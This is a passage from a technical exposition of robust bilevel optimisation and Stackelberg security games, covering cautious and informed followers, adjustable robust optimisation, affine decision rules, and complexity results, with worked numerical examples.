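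An uninformed attacker who is not cautious might assign probabilities to the possible values of a and maximise his expected gain. He would compare 4p with (1 − p) times the average value of a, and so act like an informed attacker for whom a equals that average. Since the average lies between 2 and 6, p = 0.6 limits the leader's loss to 1.2 against him as well. In this game, the robust commitment therefore protects her whether or not the attacker knows a, and whatever he believes about it.

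This protection can fail, because a cautious response may not be best for any value of the parameters. Suppose a robber can attack one of two vans or a kiosk. One van carries 6 and the other 2, and the kiosk holds 3. If he knows which van carries 6, he attacks it. If he doesn't know, has to settle on one target and wants the largest guaranteed haul, he robs the kiosk, because each van guarantees him only 2. He does this even though one of the vans certainly holds more than the kiosk. Now suppose the leader loses 1 if he robs a van and 10 if he robs the kiosk. Her worst-case loss is 1 in a model with a wait-and-see follower, but she loses 10 if the robber is cautious.

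A uniformly best response is at least as good as any alternative for every u, so it also has the best worst case. A cautious response has the best worst case but need not be uniformly best, as the kiosk shows here, since it is best for neither value of u.

If the robber can toss a coin to choose between the vans, his expected gain is 4 whichever is full. That is more than any single target guarantees him, so he strictly prefers to randomise. A follower who knows the payoffs never strictly prefers to randomise, which is why Conitzer's method of checking the follower's pure replies one at a time works. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) studies followers who evaluate uncertain payoffs with a risk measure, of which the worst case is an extreme example. For these followers a mixed reply can be the best choice, so checking the pure replies is not enough.

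The coin toss is not a best response to either set of payoffs, because an informed robber would get 6. If the vans could also carry 4 each, the coin toss would be a best response to that case, because the robber would be indifferent between the vans. More generally, suppose that the follower can randomise, that his payoffs are linear in the parameters and that the uncertainty set is convex, closed and bounded. The minimax theorem then implies that every cautious response is a best response for at least one u in the set. A guarantee calculated for an informed follower with pessimistic ties therefore also holds against a cautious uninformed one. This result does not apply to the vans with contents of exactly 6 and 2, because their uncertainty set consists of two separate points and so is not convex.

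### When some value leaves no acceptable response

A follower in a finite game always has a best response, so every commitment in the guard game has a definite worst case. This is no longer guaranteed if the follower's constraints depend on the uncertain parameters or on the leader's decision. Goerigk and colleagues therefore call a leader's decision feasible only if the follower has an optimal response for every parameter value, though the response may differ from one value to the next.

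Suppose the leader supplies a shop with x units, and the follower, who runs the shop, has to meet a demand between 4 and 8. He learns the demand before acting and can buy up to 2 more units. If x is 5, he can meet any demand up to 7 but not 8. The leader's decision is therefore feasible only if x is at least 6.

Lefebvre and Thürauf turn this into a test for larger problems. For a given leader's decision and a given u, they compute the smallest total amount by which the follower has to violate his constraints. They then maximise this amount over u. The decision is feasible exactly when the maximum is zero. In the shop example, the maximum at x = 5 is 1, reached when demand is 8, so x = 5 is infeasible.

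Infeasibility can also arise from constraints on the leader that involve the follower's response. In the example by Beck and colleagues from the last section, the leader wants x + y to be small and must keep y at or below x + 1. The follower chooses the largest y he can if u is below 0.1 and the smallest if u is above 0.1. A cautious here-and-now follower assumes that u is 0.5 and chooses the smallest y he can. The leader's best decision is then x = 1, he replies with y = 0, and the total is 1. But if he knows that u is below 0.1, he replies to x = 1 with y = 2.5, which violates her limit of 2. Her best decision against the here-and-now follower is therefore infeasible against the informed one, for whom she needs x to be at least 1.5.

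### Uncertainty compared with a hostile player

The adversary in the three-actor description is imaginary, but some games have three successive decision-makers. *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem* (2024) notes that defender–attacker–defender games have a similar three-level structure. Goerigk and colleagues give a small example in which treating the uncertainty as a hostile second player and applying the theory of such games leads to the wrong answer.

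The leader chooses x = 0 or x = 1 and wants x to be small. We can think of x = 1 as buying a safeguard at a cost of 1. The uncertain value u is then revealed. It is 0 or 1, but can be 1 only if she has not bought the safeguard. The follower moves last. He chooses y = 0 or y = 1 and must satisfy y ≥ 2u, which is impossible if u = 1.

If u is an uncertain parameter, the leader has to buy the safeguard so that the follower still has a permitted response if u turns out to be 1. The robust problem therefore has the solution x = 1 and a value of 1.

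Now let a second player choose u to make the leader's cost as high as possible, subject to leaving the third player a permitted response. If the leader chooses x = 0, the second player has to choose u = 0. The leader saves the cost of the safeguard, and the value of the three-player problem is 0.

Goerigk and colleagues attribute the difference to how each problem treats cases where the last player has no permitted response. In the robust problem, this counts as an infinitely high cost to the leader, the worst outcome the uncertainty could produce. In the three-player problem, it counts as a failure for the second player, who therefore avoids it. They compare the uncertainty to nature, which takes no account of the leader's needs, and the second player to a competitor who wants to beat the leader but has to operate in the same market and so does not want it to collapse.

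They add that their example does not rule out translating one kind of problem into the other. One way to remove the difference here is to let the follower violate his constraint and penalise the leader when he does. Suppose that her penalty is 10 for each unit by which y falls short of 2u, and that the follower keeps the shortfall as small as he can. If she chooses x = 0 and u is 1, he falls short by 1 and her penalty is 10. A hostile second player would now also choose u = 1, so the leader chooses the safeguard in both problems. The difference never arises in the guard game, because the attacker can attack either site whatever a is, so the leader can safely imagine that an enemy picks a after seeing p.

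## Robust optimisation with decisions made after the uncertainty is revealed

Robust optimisers have allowed some decisions to wait until the uncertainty is revealed for more than twenty years, so a follower who waits for the parameters may be nothing new. The contrast between robust optimisation and robust commitment has so far rested on timing, because classic robust optimisation leaves no decisions for later. *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues, 2004) divides the variables of an uncertain linear program into non-adjustable ones, which the decision-maker has to fix before learning the data, and adjustable ones, which she can choose afterwards. Goerigk and Schöbel mention a similar approach from 1995, in which Mulvey and colleagues separated design variables from control variables. The 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski,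 which Kroer and colleagues cite when they describe robust optimisation, also has a chapter on adjustable decisions.

### Letting some decisions wait

With one round of later decisions, the adjustable problem is:

minimise over x in X the largest value, for u in U, of the smallest H(x, y) for y in Y(x, u).

Here x is the early decision, u the uncertain parameter and y the later decision. Y(x, u) contains every y that satisfies the constraints, given x and u. This min–max–min problem is also called two-stage robust optimisation. An early decision is feasible if Y(x, u) is non-empty for every u.

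The static problem requires a single y that works for every u, while the adjustable problem allows a different y for each u. Any static solution is therefore also a solution to the adjustable problem, so the adjustable value can never be worse.

Suppose a buyer must obtain exactly d units of a good, where d is between 10 and 20. She can buy x units now at a price of 1 each. Once she knows d, she can buy y₁ units at 3 each and y₂ units at 5 each. She cannot return or resell anything.

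The static problem has no solution, because x + y₁ + y₂ would have to equal both 10 and 20. If the later purchases can wait, she only has to keep x at or below 10, in case demand is 10. She then buys the remaining d − x units at the lower price, so her total cost is x + 3(d − x), or 3d − 2x. This is greatest at d = 20, where it equals 60 − 2x. Her best decision is therefore x = 10, with a worst-case cost of 40.

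Waiting can also help a great deal when the static problem does have a solution. Nemirovski's lecture *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives an example in which we minimise x₁ subject to

x₂ ≥ ζx₁/2 + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂ for every ζ between 0 and ρ,

where ρ is less than 1. If x₂ is fixed in advance, the first constraint is hardest to satisfy at ζ = ρ and the second at ζ = 0. Together they require x₁ ≥ ρx₁ + 2, so x₁ must be at least 2/(1 − ρ). This is 20 for ρ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If x₂ can depend on ζ, the two hardest cases no longer have to share one x₂, and x₁ = 4 is enough for every ρ. (The exact minimum never exceeds 2.42.)

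In problems with more stages, a modeller must also specify what each decision can depend on. The order a shop places on day 5 can depend on demand up to day 4, but not on demand on day 6. In project management, this can become circular. A manager who can pay to speed up some jobs affects which jobs finish first, and therefore what she knows when she makes later decisions. In his lecture, Nemirovski suggests letting each decision depend only on jobs that must always finish before it. A wait-and-see follower is simpler to model because he knows all the parameters when he chooses.

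### Affine decision rules

Solving an adjustable problem means finding a function that gives the later decision for each parameter value. Such functions can be too complicated to write down. Nemirovski's lecture mentions polynomials of degree 10 in 20 variables, which have about 30 million coefficients each. The adjustable problem can be NP-hard even if everything in it is linear (Marandi and den Hertog, 2017, *When are static and adjustable robust optimization problems with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?*).

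Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore restricted the later decisions to affine functions of the parameters:

y(u) = y⁰ + Qu.

The decision-maker fixes the vector y⁰ and the matrix Q in advance, and calculates y when she learns u. In the purchasing problem, we can write y₁ = α + βd and y₂ = γ + δd. Total purchases equal d for every d exactly when β + δ = 1 and x + α + γ = 0. The only unknowns are then x and the four coefficients, none of which depends on d, so this is again a static robust problem. Its solution is x = 10, y₁ = d − 10 and y₂ = 0.

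Gorissen and colleagues show that the three-step derivation for static problems also works here, provided the coefficients multiplying the later decisions are certain, a condition known as fixed recourse. Without it, an uncertain coefficient would multiply a decision that depends on the uncertainty, and the constraint would contain squares or products of uncertain numbers.

An affine rule may be optimal in the worst case but cost more than necessary in other cases. Suppose that the cheaper supplier can deliver at most 5 units. With x = 10 and a demand of 20, the buyer needs 5 units from each supplier and pays 50 in total. The affine rule y₁ = y₂ = (d − 10)/2 also has a worst-case cost of 50. But if demand is 15, a buyer following the rule buys 2.5 units from each supplier and pays 30 in total, whereas buying all 5 units from the cheaper one would bring the total to 25.

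Affine rules can also have a worse guarantee. Suppose that demand at two workshops differs from the forecast by z₁ and z₂, where |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1, and that correcting a deviation takes as many hours as its size. A manager who can assign staff freely after seeing the deviations never needs more than 1 hour in total. Any rule must give the first workshop at least 1 hour when z₁ = 1 and when z₁ = −1. Halfway between these cases, at z₁ = z₂ = 0, an affine rule gives it the average of the two amounts, which is again at least 1 hour. The same is true of the second workshop, so an affine rule needs at least 2 hours even when nothing deviates, which is no better than giving each workshop a fixed hour.

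*A Tractable Approach for designing Piecewise Affine Policies* (2018) gives examples in which the best affine rule costs on the order of √m times the adjustable optimum, where m is the number of constraints. The early decision alone already costs that much in these examples, so using the affine rule only to choose x and finding the best y later would not help. However, Gorissen and colleagues report that affine rules are optimal or nearly optimal in many practical problems, such as managing stocks. Marandi and den Hertog cite a proof that affine rules are optimal in linear problems with uncertain right-hand sides if the uncertainty set is a simplex, such as an interval or a triangle. This explains why the affine rule achieved the best guarantee in both versions of the purchasing problem.

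Goerigk and Schöbel mention another restriction, finite adaptability, in which the planner prepares a small number of complete plans so that at least one works in each possible scenario.

### When waiting gains nothing

Waiting does not always improve the guarantee. If the buyer has to obtain at least d units instead of exactly d, she can buy 20 units now for a total of 20. No plan, even one that buys later, guarantees a lower cost, because demand may be 20 and no supplier charges less than 1 per unit.

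Nemirovski's lecture proves that the adjustable and static values of a linear problem are equal if each constraint has its own uncertain parameters, which vary independently of those in the other constraints, and if the uncertainty set and the set of possible decisions are both convex, closed and bounded. Marandi and den Hertog extend this to constraints that are convex in the adjustable variables and concave in the parameters. The parameters of the objective must also be separate from those of the constraints.

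To see why, suppose that no single y achieves a given target for every u. Then, counting the target as a constraint, for every y some parameter value violates some constraint. A minimax argument gives a finite list of such violations, with weights, such that the weighted total violation is positive for every y. Each constraint may appear on the list with several parameter values. We replace these values by their weighted average, which the set contains because it is convex. Since the constraints have separate parameters, the averages for different constraints can all occur together. At this combination, the weighted total is still positive for every y, so every y violates some constraint. Someone who chose y after seeing this combination would therefore miss the target too.

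The two depots, whose demands add up to at most 1, show why the parameters have to be separate. A planner who can distribute the stock after seeing the demands needs 1 unit, instead of the 2 she would need if she distributed it beforehand. If both demands could be 1 at once, she would need 2 units either way. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) derives bounds on how much a planner can gain by adjusting, based on how the uncertainty is coupled across constraints.

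An uncertain equation creates the same kind of coupling. Buying exactly d means buying at least d and at most d, and both conditions involve the same demand. Marandi and den Hertog therefore exclude uncertain equations from their result. They note that modellers usually solve such an equation for one of the adjustable variables, which already makes that variable depend on the parameters.

If only prices are uncertain, the uncertain parameters appear in the objective but not in the constraints. *Robust Market Equilibria under Uncertain Cost* (2021) proves that adjusting decisions after the prices are revealed does not improve the robust value in this case if the set of possible decisions is compact. Suppose a buyer needs one litre of oil and has two suppliers, whose prices per litre are each between 2 and 4 and always add up to 6. If she orders half a litre from each in advance, she always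 pays 3. If she waits and buys from the cheaper supplier, she still pays 3 in the worst case, when both charge the same price.

This requires both sets to be convex. If she must order the whole litre from one supplier, ordering in advance could cost her 4, but waiting still limits the cost to 3. If one supplier will charge 2 and the other 4, but she doesn't know which in advance, waiting guarantees a cost of 2, while splitting the order evenly in advance costs 3.

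Even when the guarantees are equal, a buyer who waits may do better outside the worst case. In the original oil example, she pays only 2 if the prices turn out to be 2 and 4. Marandi and den Hertog make the same point about average results, but they also note that static solutions allow preparations to begin immediately, because no part of the plan depends on information still to come.

### An agent with other interests

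Suppose now that, in the example of buying exactly d units, an agent makes the later purchases and earns a commission on y₂, the units bought at a price of 5. This changes only the objective of the person who chooses later. The buyer still chooses x first, and the agent chooses y₁ and y₂ after learning d. Because of his commission, he buys all d − x remaining units at the higher price. The buyer's worst-case cost is therefore x + 5(20 − x) = 100 − 4x, so she still chooses x = 10 but pays up to 60 instead of 40.

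| Who makes the later purchases | Purchases after x = 10 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all amounts fixed in advance) | – | No solution |
| The buyer | y₁ = d − 10 | 40 |
| An agent with a commission on y₁ | y₁ = d − 10 | 40 |
| An agent with a commission on y₂ | y₂ = d − 10 | 60 |
| An agent with a fixed fee, optimistic ties | y₁ = d − 10 | 40 |
| An agent with a fixed fee, pessimistic ties | y₂ = d − 10 | 60 |

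The buyer can get the adjustable result even if the agent's objective differs from hers. An agent paid a commission on y₁ makes the purchases she would have made, even though he isn't trying to save her money. An agent paid a fixed fee is indifferent between purchases, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. When the buyer chooses for herself, ties don't matter, because the tied choices are equally good for her.

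The agent's objective can also change what she should do first. Suppose that early units cost 4 instead of 1. If she makes the later purchases herself, her worst-case cost is 4x + 3(20 − x) = 60 + x, so she buys nothing now. If the agent with a commission on y₂ makes them, her worst-case cost is 4x + 5(20 − x) = 100 − x, so she buys 10 units now and pays at most 90. If she solved the adjustable problem and then left the later purchases to this agent, she would buy nothing now and could pay 100.

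A follower can never give the leader a better guarantee than she would have if she chose y herself after learning the parameters, because his response to any x and u is a decision she could have made. The adjustable value is therefore a lower bound on her worst-case cost, but the bound may be poor. In the purchasing problem, we can make the gap as large as we like by raising the second supplier's price.

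The adjustable problem would be absurd for the guard game, because the leader would choose the site of the attack as well as the patrols. She would keep the guard at site 1 and have the attack take place there, with no loss. The value of a would not matter to her, because it affects only what the attacker gains. It matters to her in the guard game only because the attacker chooses the site according to his own payoffs.

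### Translating one kind of problem into the other

Goerigk and colleagues prove that every two-stage robust problem is a robust bilevel problem with a wait-and-see follower who shares the leader's objective. The follower chooses y to minimise H, as the leader would. His best responses attain the inner minimum of the two-stage problem, so the leader faces the same choice with the same worst-case objective values. Lefebvre and Thürauf also describe two-stage robust optimisation as the special case in which the leader's and follower's objectives coincide, and note that the two typically differ in bilevel problems.

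Adjustable robust optimisation is thus contained in the theory of games against wait-and-see followers. Goerigk and colleagues also give a translation in the opposite direction. Suppose that the leader wants to minimise F(x, y) and the follower wants to minimise f(x, y). Let χ(x, u) be the lowest value of f that he can reach, given x and u. The robust bilevel problem then becomes a two-stage problem in which the leader chooses y herself, subject to his constraints and to

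f(x, y) ≤ χ(x, u).

This extra constraint limits her to his best responses. With the commission on y₂, for example, the agent can buy at most d − x at the higher price. The constraint is then y₂ ≥ d − x, which forces y₂ = d − x and y₁ = 0. Her guarantee is again 60.

The difficulty is that χ, the follower's optimal-value function, is itself the result of an optimisation problem. Goerigk and colleagues stress that it is usually unknown or has no compact formula. There are exceptions. For a follower with a linear program, duality provides a compact description, and for a follower with a short list of actions, χ comes from comparing them. In the guard game, the attacker's highest expected gain is simply the larger of a(1 − p) and 4p. If q is the probability that he attacks site 1, the extra constraint is

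q·a(1 − p) + (1 − q)·4p ≥ the larger of a(1 − p) and 4p.

The result is an adjustable problem with the early decision p and the later decision q, and its solution is the robust commitment.

Affine rules do not help here, however. At p = 0.55, q has to be 0 when a is below about 4.89 and 1 when it is above, and no affine function of a can make that jump. The same is true, with a different threshold, for every p between 1/3 and 0.6, so an affine rule works only for values of p at which one site is best for every a. If p can be at most 0.55, the leader therefore loses 4 instead of 2.7, the same loss as with a uniformly best response. The problem doesn't have fixed recourse either, because the uncertain a multiplies q. Finite adaptability suits this game better, since one plan for each site covers every case.

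Goerigk and colleagues also connect ordinary games with static robust optimisation. They show that an optimistic bilevel problem without any uncertainty is equivalent to a static robust problem in x and y with the constraint

f(x, y) ≤ f(x, ỹ) for every ỹ in U(x),

where U(x) contains all the responses that the follower's constraints allow. In other words, his response has to be at least as good for him as any alternative. The alternatives take the place of uncertain parameters, although nobody is uncertain about anything. The set U(x) may depend on the leader's decision, because her decision may affect what the follower is able to do. In the guard game it doesn't, since the attacker can always choose either site.

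This equivalence concerns pairs (x, y), and a best pair may not exist even when a best x does. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) give an example in which the leader chooses x between 0 and 1 and wants x − y to be small, and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1. The follower is content with any y below 1 when x = 0, and chooses y = 1 when x is positive. If we judge each x by the lowest value that x − y can approach, x = 0 is best, with a value of −1. But no pair reaches −1, so the static robust problem has no solution. This cannot happen in a finite game under the optimistic rule.

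We can compare all the problems in the same terms if we combine the follower's alternatives with real uncertainty about his payoffs. Suppose the decision-maker or leader has set a target for her own result, and we treat that target as a constraint.

| Problem | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Static robust | One x and one y that satisfy the constraints for every u |
| Adjustable robust | One x such that, for every u, some y satisfies the constraints |
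| Uniformly best response | One r and one f that meet the target, with f at least as good for the follower as every alternative for every u |
| Robust commitment | One r such that, for every u, some f meets the target and is at least as good for the follower as every alternative |

Requiring a single response to be best for all possible payoffs is static robust optimisation over both the payoffs and the alternative responses. A robust commitment has the same structure as an adjustable solution, except that the response the follower chooses after the uncertainty is revealed must also be at least as good as every alternative.

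For these reasons Goerigk and colleagues describe bilevel optimisation as the more general subject, but they have not proved that it is strictly more general. They suspect that robust bilevel problems cannot be translated into two-stage robust problems without optimal-value functions, but they have not ruled it out. Complexity theorists arrange problems in a polynomial hierarchy, whose levels correspond to the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". Goerigk and colleagues expect that using optimal-value functions as ordinary constraints would merge two levels that most complexity theorists believe are distinct, but they leave a proof to future work.

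### Is there a nominal program?

Kroer and colleagues say that their model, unlike robust optimisation, has no nominal program. The guard game does have one, so the kind of robust counterpart we form from it is what matters.

The static counterpart requires a single follower response that is best for every realisation of the uncertainty, which Kroer and colleagues do not want. They are therefore right to draw a contrast with static robust optimisation, but their explanation for it is wrong.

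The claim fails for adjustable robust optimisation. If we let the site depend on a but keep the best-response constraint, the adjustable counterpart is exactly the problem of finding a robust commitment. Similarly, Kroer and colleagues first write a program for known payoffs and then extend it to uncertain ones.

The nominal program doesn't specify which decisions can wait, even in adjustable problems with a single decision-maker. If the buyer knew that demand would be 15, she would buy 15 units now at a total cost of 15, whether she or an agent was responsible for later purchases. In both cases, we have to add the timing ourselves.

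In a game, we must also keep the best-response constraint when the follower responds after the uncertainty is revealed. Without it, the adjustable counterpart would let the leader choose the attack and achieve a loss of zero. Even with the constraint, the counterpart breaks ties in her favour, because she minimises over the follower's best responses.

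## Rules of robust optimisation that fail when a follower responds

In classic robust optimisation with linear constraints, the solution stays the same if modellers keep only the uncertainty set's extreme points (its corners, if it is a polyhedron), replace the set with its convex hull, or let the data of different constraints vary independently. When a follower responds to the revealed parameters, each of these changes can alter what the leader can guarantee.

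Filling in the set or ignoring a dependence only adds parameter values, so the leader's calculated guarantee remains valid, though it may be weaker than necessary. Keeping only the extreme points is more dangerous because it removes values, and she may then rely on a false guarantee.

### Worst cases inside the set

For a fixed decision, a linear constraint is hardest to satisfy at an extreme point because a linear function on a polyhedron is largest at a corner. The rule also holds for a single decision-maker who chooses y after learning u, if y is continuous and u affects only the right-hand sides of linear constraints. Suppose y₁ is her best decision at u₁ and y₂ is her best at u₂. Halfway between u₁ and u₂, the average of y₁ and y₂ satisfies the constraints, and its objective value is the average of theirs. Her best decision there is at least as good as this average, so no value between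 u₁ and u₂ can be worse for her than both of them.

With a follower, the average is still available, but he may prefer another response. In an example by Lefebvre and Thürauf, the leader chooses x between −1 and 1, and u then takes a value between −2 and 2. The follower wants the smallest y that is at least x + u and at least −(x + u), so he chooses y = |x + u|. The leader wants y to be large, so her cost is −|x + u|. The worst value of u for her is −x, where the follower chooses y = 0 and her cost is 0. Since x is between −1 and 1, this worst value is never at either end of u's interval.

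At x = 0, for instance, the follower chooses y = 2 at both u = −2 and u = 2. He could also choose 2 at u = 0, but he prefers 0. A leader who checked only the two ends would expect a cost of −2, but she can guarantee no better than 0. If she, like the follower, wanted y to be small, her cost would be |x + u|, which is greatest at one of the ends.

Checking only the extreme points is still enough to test whether a commitment is feasible. Lefebvre and Thürauf prove that in their feasibility test, the amount by which the follower has to violate his constraints is largest at an extreme point. This amount doesn't depend on the follower's objective, so the averaging argument applies again. In the shop example, where demand is between 4 and 8, the leader only needs to check that it can meet demands of 4 and 8.

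Their proof assumes that the follower's decisions are continuous. If he has to choose a whole number y equal to u, he can do so at u = 0 and u = 1 but not at u = 0.5. The averaging argument fails because the average of two whole numbers may not be a whole number.

We could solve the guard game by checking only the ends of the interval for a. Checking only the corners of the uncertainty set works whenever the follower has just two possible responses and his payoffs are linear in the parameters, because the difference between his two payoffs for a given commitment is then a linear function of the parameters, plus a constant. So if he prefers a response anywhere in a bounded polyhedral set, he also prefers it at one of the corners. With three responses, he may prefer one of them only in the middle of the set.

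*The robust bilevel continuous knapsack problem* (Buchheim and Henke, 2022) gives an example of this about providing lorry space. Suppose the leader has provided 1.5 units of space, and the follower has one unit of each of three goods. The follower's profit is 3 on good 1, 2 on good 2 and somewhere between 1 and 4 on good 3. The leader loses 1 for each unit of good 1 that the follower loads, gains 1 for each unit of good 2, and is unaffected by good 3.

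| Follower's profit on good 3 | What he loads | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of good 1, half of good 2 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | All of good 1, half of good 3 | −1 |
| 4 | All of good 3, half of good 1 | −0.5 |

The leader does worst if good 3 is second in the follower's order, which requires its profit to be between 2 and 3. If there were 1 or 2 units of space, she could find her worst payoff by checking only the ends of the interval, because he would load whole units and her payoff would depend only on which goods he loads. With 1.5 units, he loads only part of the last good, so her payoff also depends on which good is last.

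### Filling in the set

Because the follower's response can vary, the leader may do well at two parameter values and badly between them. Suppose that in the example by Lefebvre and Thürauf, u can only be −2 or 2. The leader's worst-case cost is then |x| − 2, so she chooses x = 0 and her cost is −2. If u can take any value from −2 to 2, her worst-case cost is 0 for every x, so she can no longer guarantee a cost below 0.

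In that example, x = 0 is still one of the leader's best choices after we fill in the set, but Buchheim and Henke show that filling in the set can also change her best commitment. In their example, the leader chooses how much space to provide, from 0 to 5 units, and there are five goods of one unit each. Her gains per unit loaded are 2, −1, 1, −2 and 0 for goods 1 to 5. The follower earns 5, 4, 3 and 2 on goods 1 to 4, so he always loads those four in that order.

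If the follower's profit on good 5 is either 1 or 6, he loads it last or first, respectively. The leader does best by providing 2.5 units, which guarantees her 1.5. If his profit can be anything between 1 and 6, he may load good 5 at any point in the order, and 2.5 units guarantee her only 1. For example, he might load goods 1 and 2 and then half of good 5. She then does better by providing 5/3 or 10/3 units, either of which guarantees her 4/3.

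The rule can fail even without conflicting interests. In the oil example from the last section, which has no follower, allowing averages of the two possible pairs of prices raises a waiting buyer's worst-case cost from 2 to 3. The averaging argument does not apply because the uncertain prices multiply the amounts she buys later. The follower's profits in the lorry problem are uncertain in a similar way, so the example with cost −|x + u| is clearer evidence that a follower makes a difference. In that example, u affects only the right-hand sides of the follower's constraints.

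The rule does not always fail with a follower, either. In *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem*, the leader and the follower choose whole items until they have a required number between them. The leader pays for all the items at her own costs, while the follower minimises his. If each of his costs can vary independently, the leader does equally well whether each can lie anywhere in an interval or only at one of its ends. This equivalence fails when the players can choose fractions of items, for the same reason as with 1.5 units of lorry space.

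### Treating parameters as independent

Suppose a follower gets 1.5 from action A, d₁ from B and d₂ from C. The leader gets 0 if the follower chooses A and 1 otherwise. If (d₁, d₂) is either (1, 2) or (2, 1), one of B and C gives the follower 2, so the follower never chooses A and the leader is sure to get 1.

Suppose a modeller records only that d₁ and d₂ are each 1 or 2. This adds the cases (2, 2) and (1, 1). The first doesn't lower the leader's guarantee, but in the second the follower prefers A, so the guarantee falls to 0.

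In static robust optimisation, we can check each constraint against its own data because the decision is the same in every case. Here, A is the follower's best response only if it beats B and C at the same parameter values. B and C can each give the follower a lower payoff than A, but in the original set they never both do so at the same parameter values. Neither set has a uniformly best response, but the leader's guarantee against a wait-and-see follower depends on how the payoffs vary together.

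Ignoring a dependence between uncertain values can also change the leader's commitment. Suppose again that both sites in the guard game store the same metal, and that each site's value to the attacker is the metal's unknown price, between 2 and 6. At p = 0.5 he is indifferent whatever the price, so under the optimistic rule he attacks site 2 and the leader loses 1. If she treats the two values as independent, she has to consider a value of 6 at site 1 and 2 at site 2, which is impossible because the metal has only one price. To keep the attacker away from site 1 in that case, she needs p = 0.75, and she loses 1.5.

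This rule fails even for a single decision-maker who can adjust later, as in the two-depot example. The table compares linear problems that have continuous decisions and uncertainty only in the right-hand sides of the constraints.

| Simplification | Everything fixed in advance | Decision-maker adjusts later | Follower responds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only extreme points | Valid | Valid | Valid for feasibility, but not always for the leader's cost |
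| Replace the set by its convex hull | Valid | Valid | Can change the solution |
| Let the data of different constraints vary independently | Valid | Can change the solution | Can change the solution |

### How much harder the problem becomes

The shape of the uncertainty set also affects how hard it is to compute a robust commitment. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. One example is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Checking a proposed selection is easy, but finding one may be hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give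 one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions that ask whether there is an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds. These seem harder than questions in NP, because a proposed x may have to be checked against far too many values of y. A Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem is at least as hard as every question in this class. The question of whether some commitment guarantees the leader a given payoff has a similar form, since the commitment has to work for every u.

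Buchheim, Henke and Hommelsheim (2021), in *On the Complexity of Robust Bilevel Optimization With Uncertain Follower's Objective*, study a leader who makes a set of yes-or-no choices. The follower then solves a linear program whose right-hand sides depend on those choices, and only his objective is uncertain. Without uncertainty, the leader's problem is no harder than the problems in NP, because we can check any proposed set of choices by solving the follower's linear program. If each coefficient of the follower's objective can lie anywhere in an interval, the leader's problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and even finding the worst case for one fixed set of choices can be NP-hard.

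In their proof, an adversary controls the follower by choosing the uncertain coefficients cᵢ, each between −1 and 1. The follower chooses each yᵢ between 0 and 1 and earns cᵢ per unit. He therefore chooses yᵢ = 1 if cᵢ is 1, and yᵢ = 0 if cᵢ is −1, so the adversary can make him choose any combination of zeros and ones. The leader gets 1 if a logical formula in x and y is true, and 0 if it is false. She can guarantee herself 1 exactly when some x makes the formula true for every y, and deciding whether such an x exists is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. This version assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and Buchheim and colleagues adapt it to the case where he breaks them against her.

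The adversary only needs the values −1 and 1, so the problem is just as hard if each coefficient independently takes one of two values. With 50 coefficients, there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations. If the input lists every possible combination, we can evaluate a decision by solving the follower's problem once per combination. The leader's problem is then no harder than the problems in NP. It can still be NP-hard with only two combinations, even when it is tractable without uncertainty. Replacing the list with its convex hull can make the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again.

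With a single decision-maker, the comparison between intervals and lists is reversed. Intervals in the objective add no difficulty, because we can replace each coefficient with the worse end of its interval, while a list of two scenarios can make an easy problem NP-hard. With a follower, the worst value for the leader may lie inside the interval, because a coefficient affects her only through his choice. If some of the follower's decisions are also yes-or-no, interval uncertainty can make the problem harder still, raising it to the next level of the polynomial hierarchy.

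These results show how hard such problems can be, but particular problems may be much easier. For example, Buchheim and Henke show that the lorry problem stays tractable for both lists and intervals.

| What is known about the follower's objective | Leader with yes-or-no decisions, follower with a linear program | Lorry problem |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all possible objectives | Can be NP-hard, but no harder than NP | Polynomial time |
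| An interval for each coefficient | Can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Polynomial time |
| A separate finite list for each coefficient | Can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |
| The convex hull of a list of objectives | Can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

The lorry problem is easier when each good's profit can take any value in an interval than when it can take only the two end values. With intervals, the adversary can set a good's profit so that the follower loads it last and only in part, which makes it straightforward to fill the space in the way that is worst for the leader. In the hard instances that Buchheim and Henke construct for separate lists, the adversary has to find whole goods that exactly fill a given space, which is the subset-sum problem.

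They also prove that the lorry problem is NP-hard for ellipsoids and for budgets that limit the total deviation. They point out that the result for budgets may not carry over to budgets that limit the number of coefficients that deviate. The two kinds of budget were equivalent in the producer's problem, but they are not equivalent when there is a follower.

Some of this hardness appears only when the numbers in the problem are very large. For the lorry problem with separate finite lists, *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem* gives a method that runs in time polynomial in the numbers themselves, rather than in their number of digits, which answers a question Buchheim and Henke left open. The selection problem is tractable for lists, intervals and separate finite lists if the leader and the follower choose from separate sets of whole items. If they can both choose some of the same items, even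 an ordinary list of objectives makes the problem NP-hard, but it remains tractable when the number of scenarios is fixed. A polynomial-time method also finds a solution whose objective value is at most twice the optimum.

Planners are unlikely to meet the Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems of Buchheim and colleagues, which encode logical formulas. In *Robust bilevel optimization*, Kis, Kovács and Mészáros (2025) consider a more practical problem, in which an electricity supplier sets tariffs and consumers decide when to use power. The consumers' objectives are uncertain and lie in a polyhedral set. Lefebvre and Thürauf report that Kis and colleagues prove this type of problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even though the leader's decision does not affect which responses the followers can choose. Lefebvre and Thürauf add that the results do not directly extend to their own model, where the uncertainty is in the follower's constraints.

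### When no optimal commitment exists

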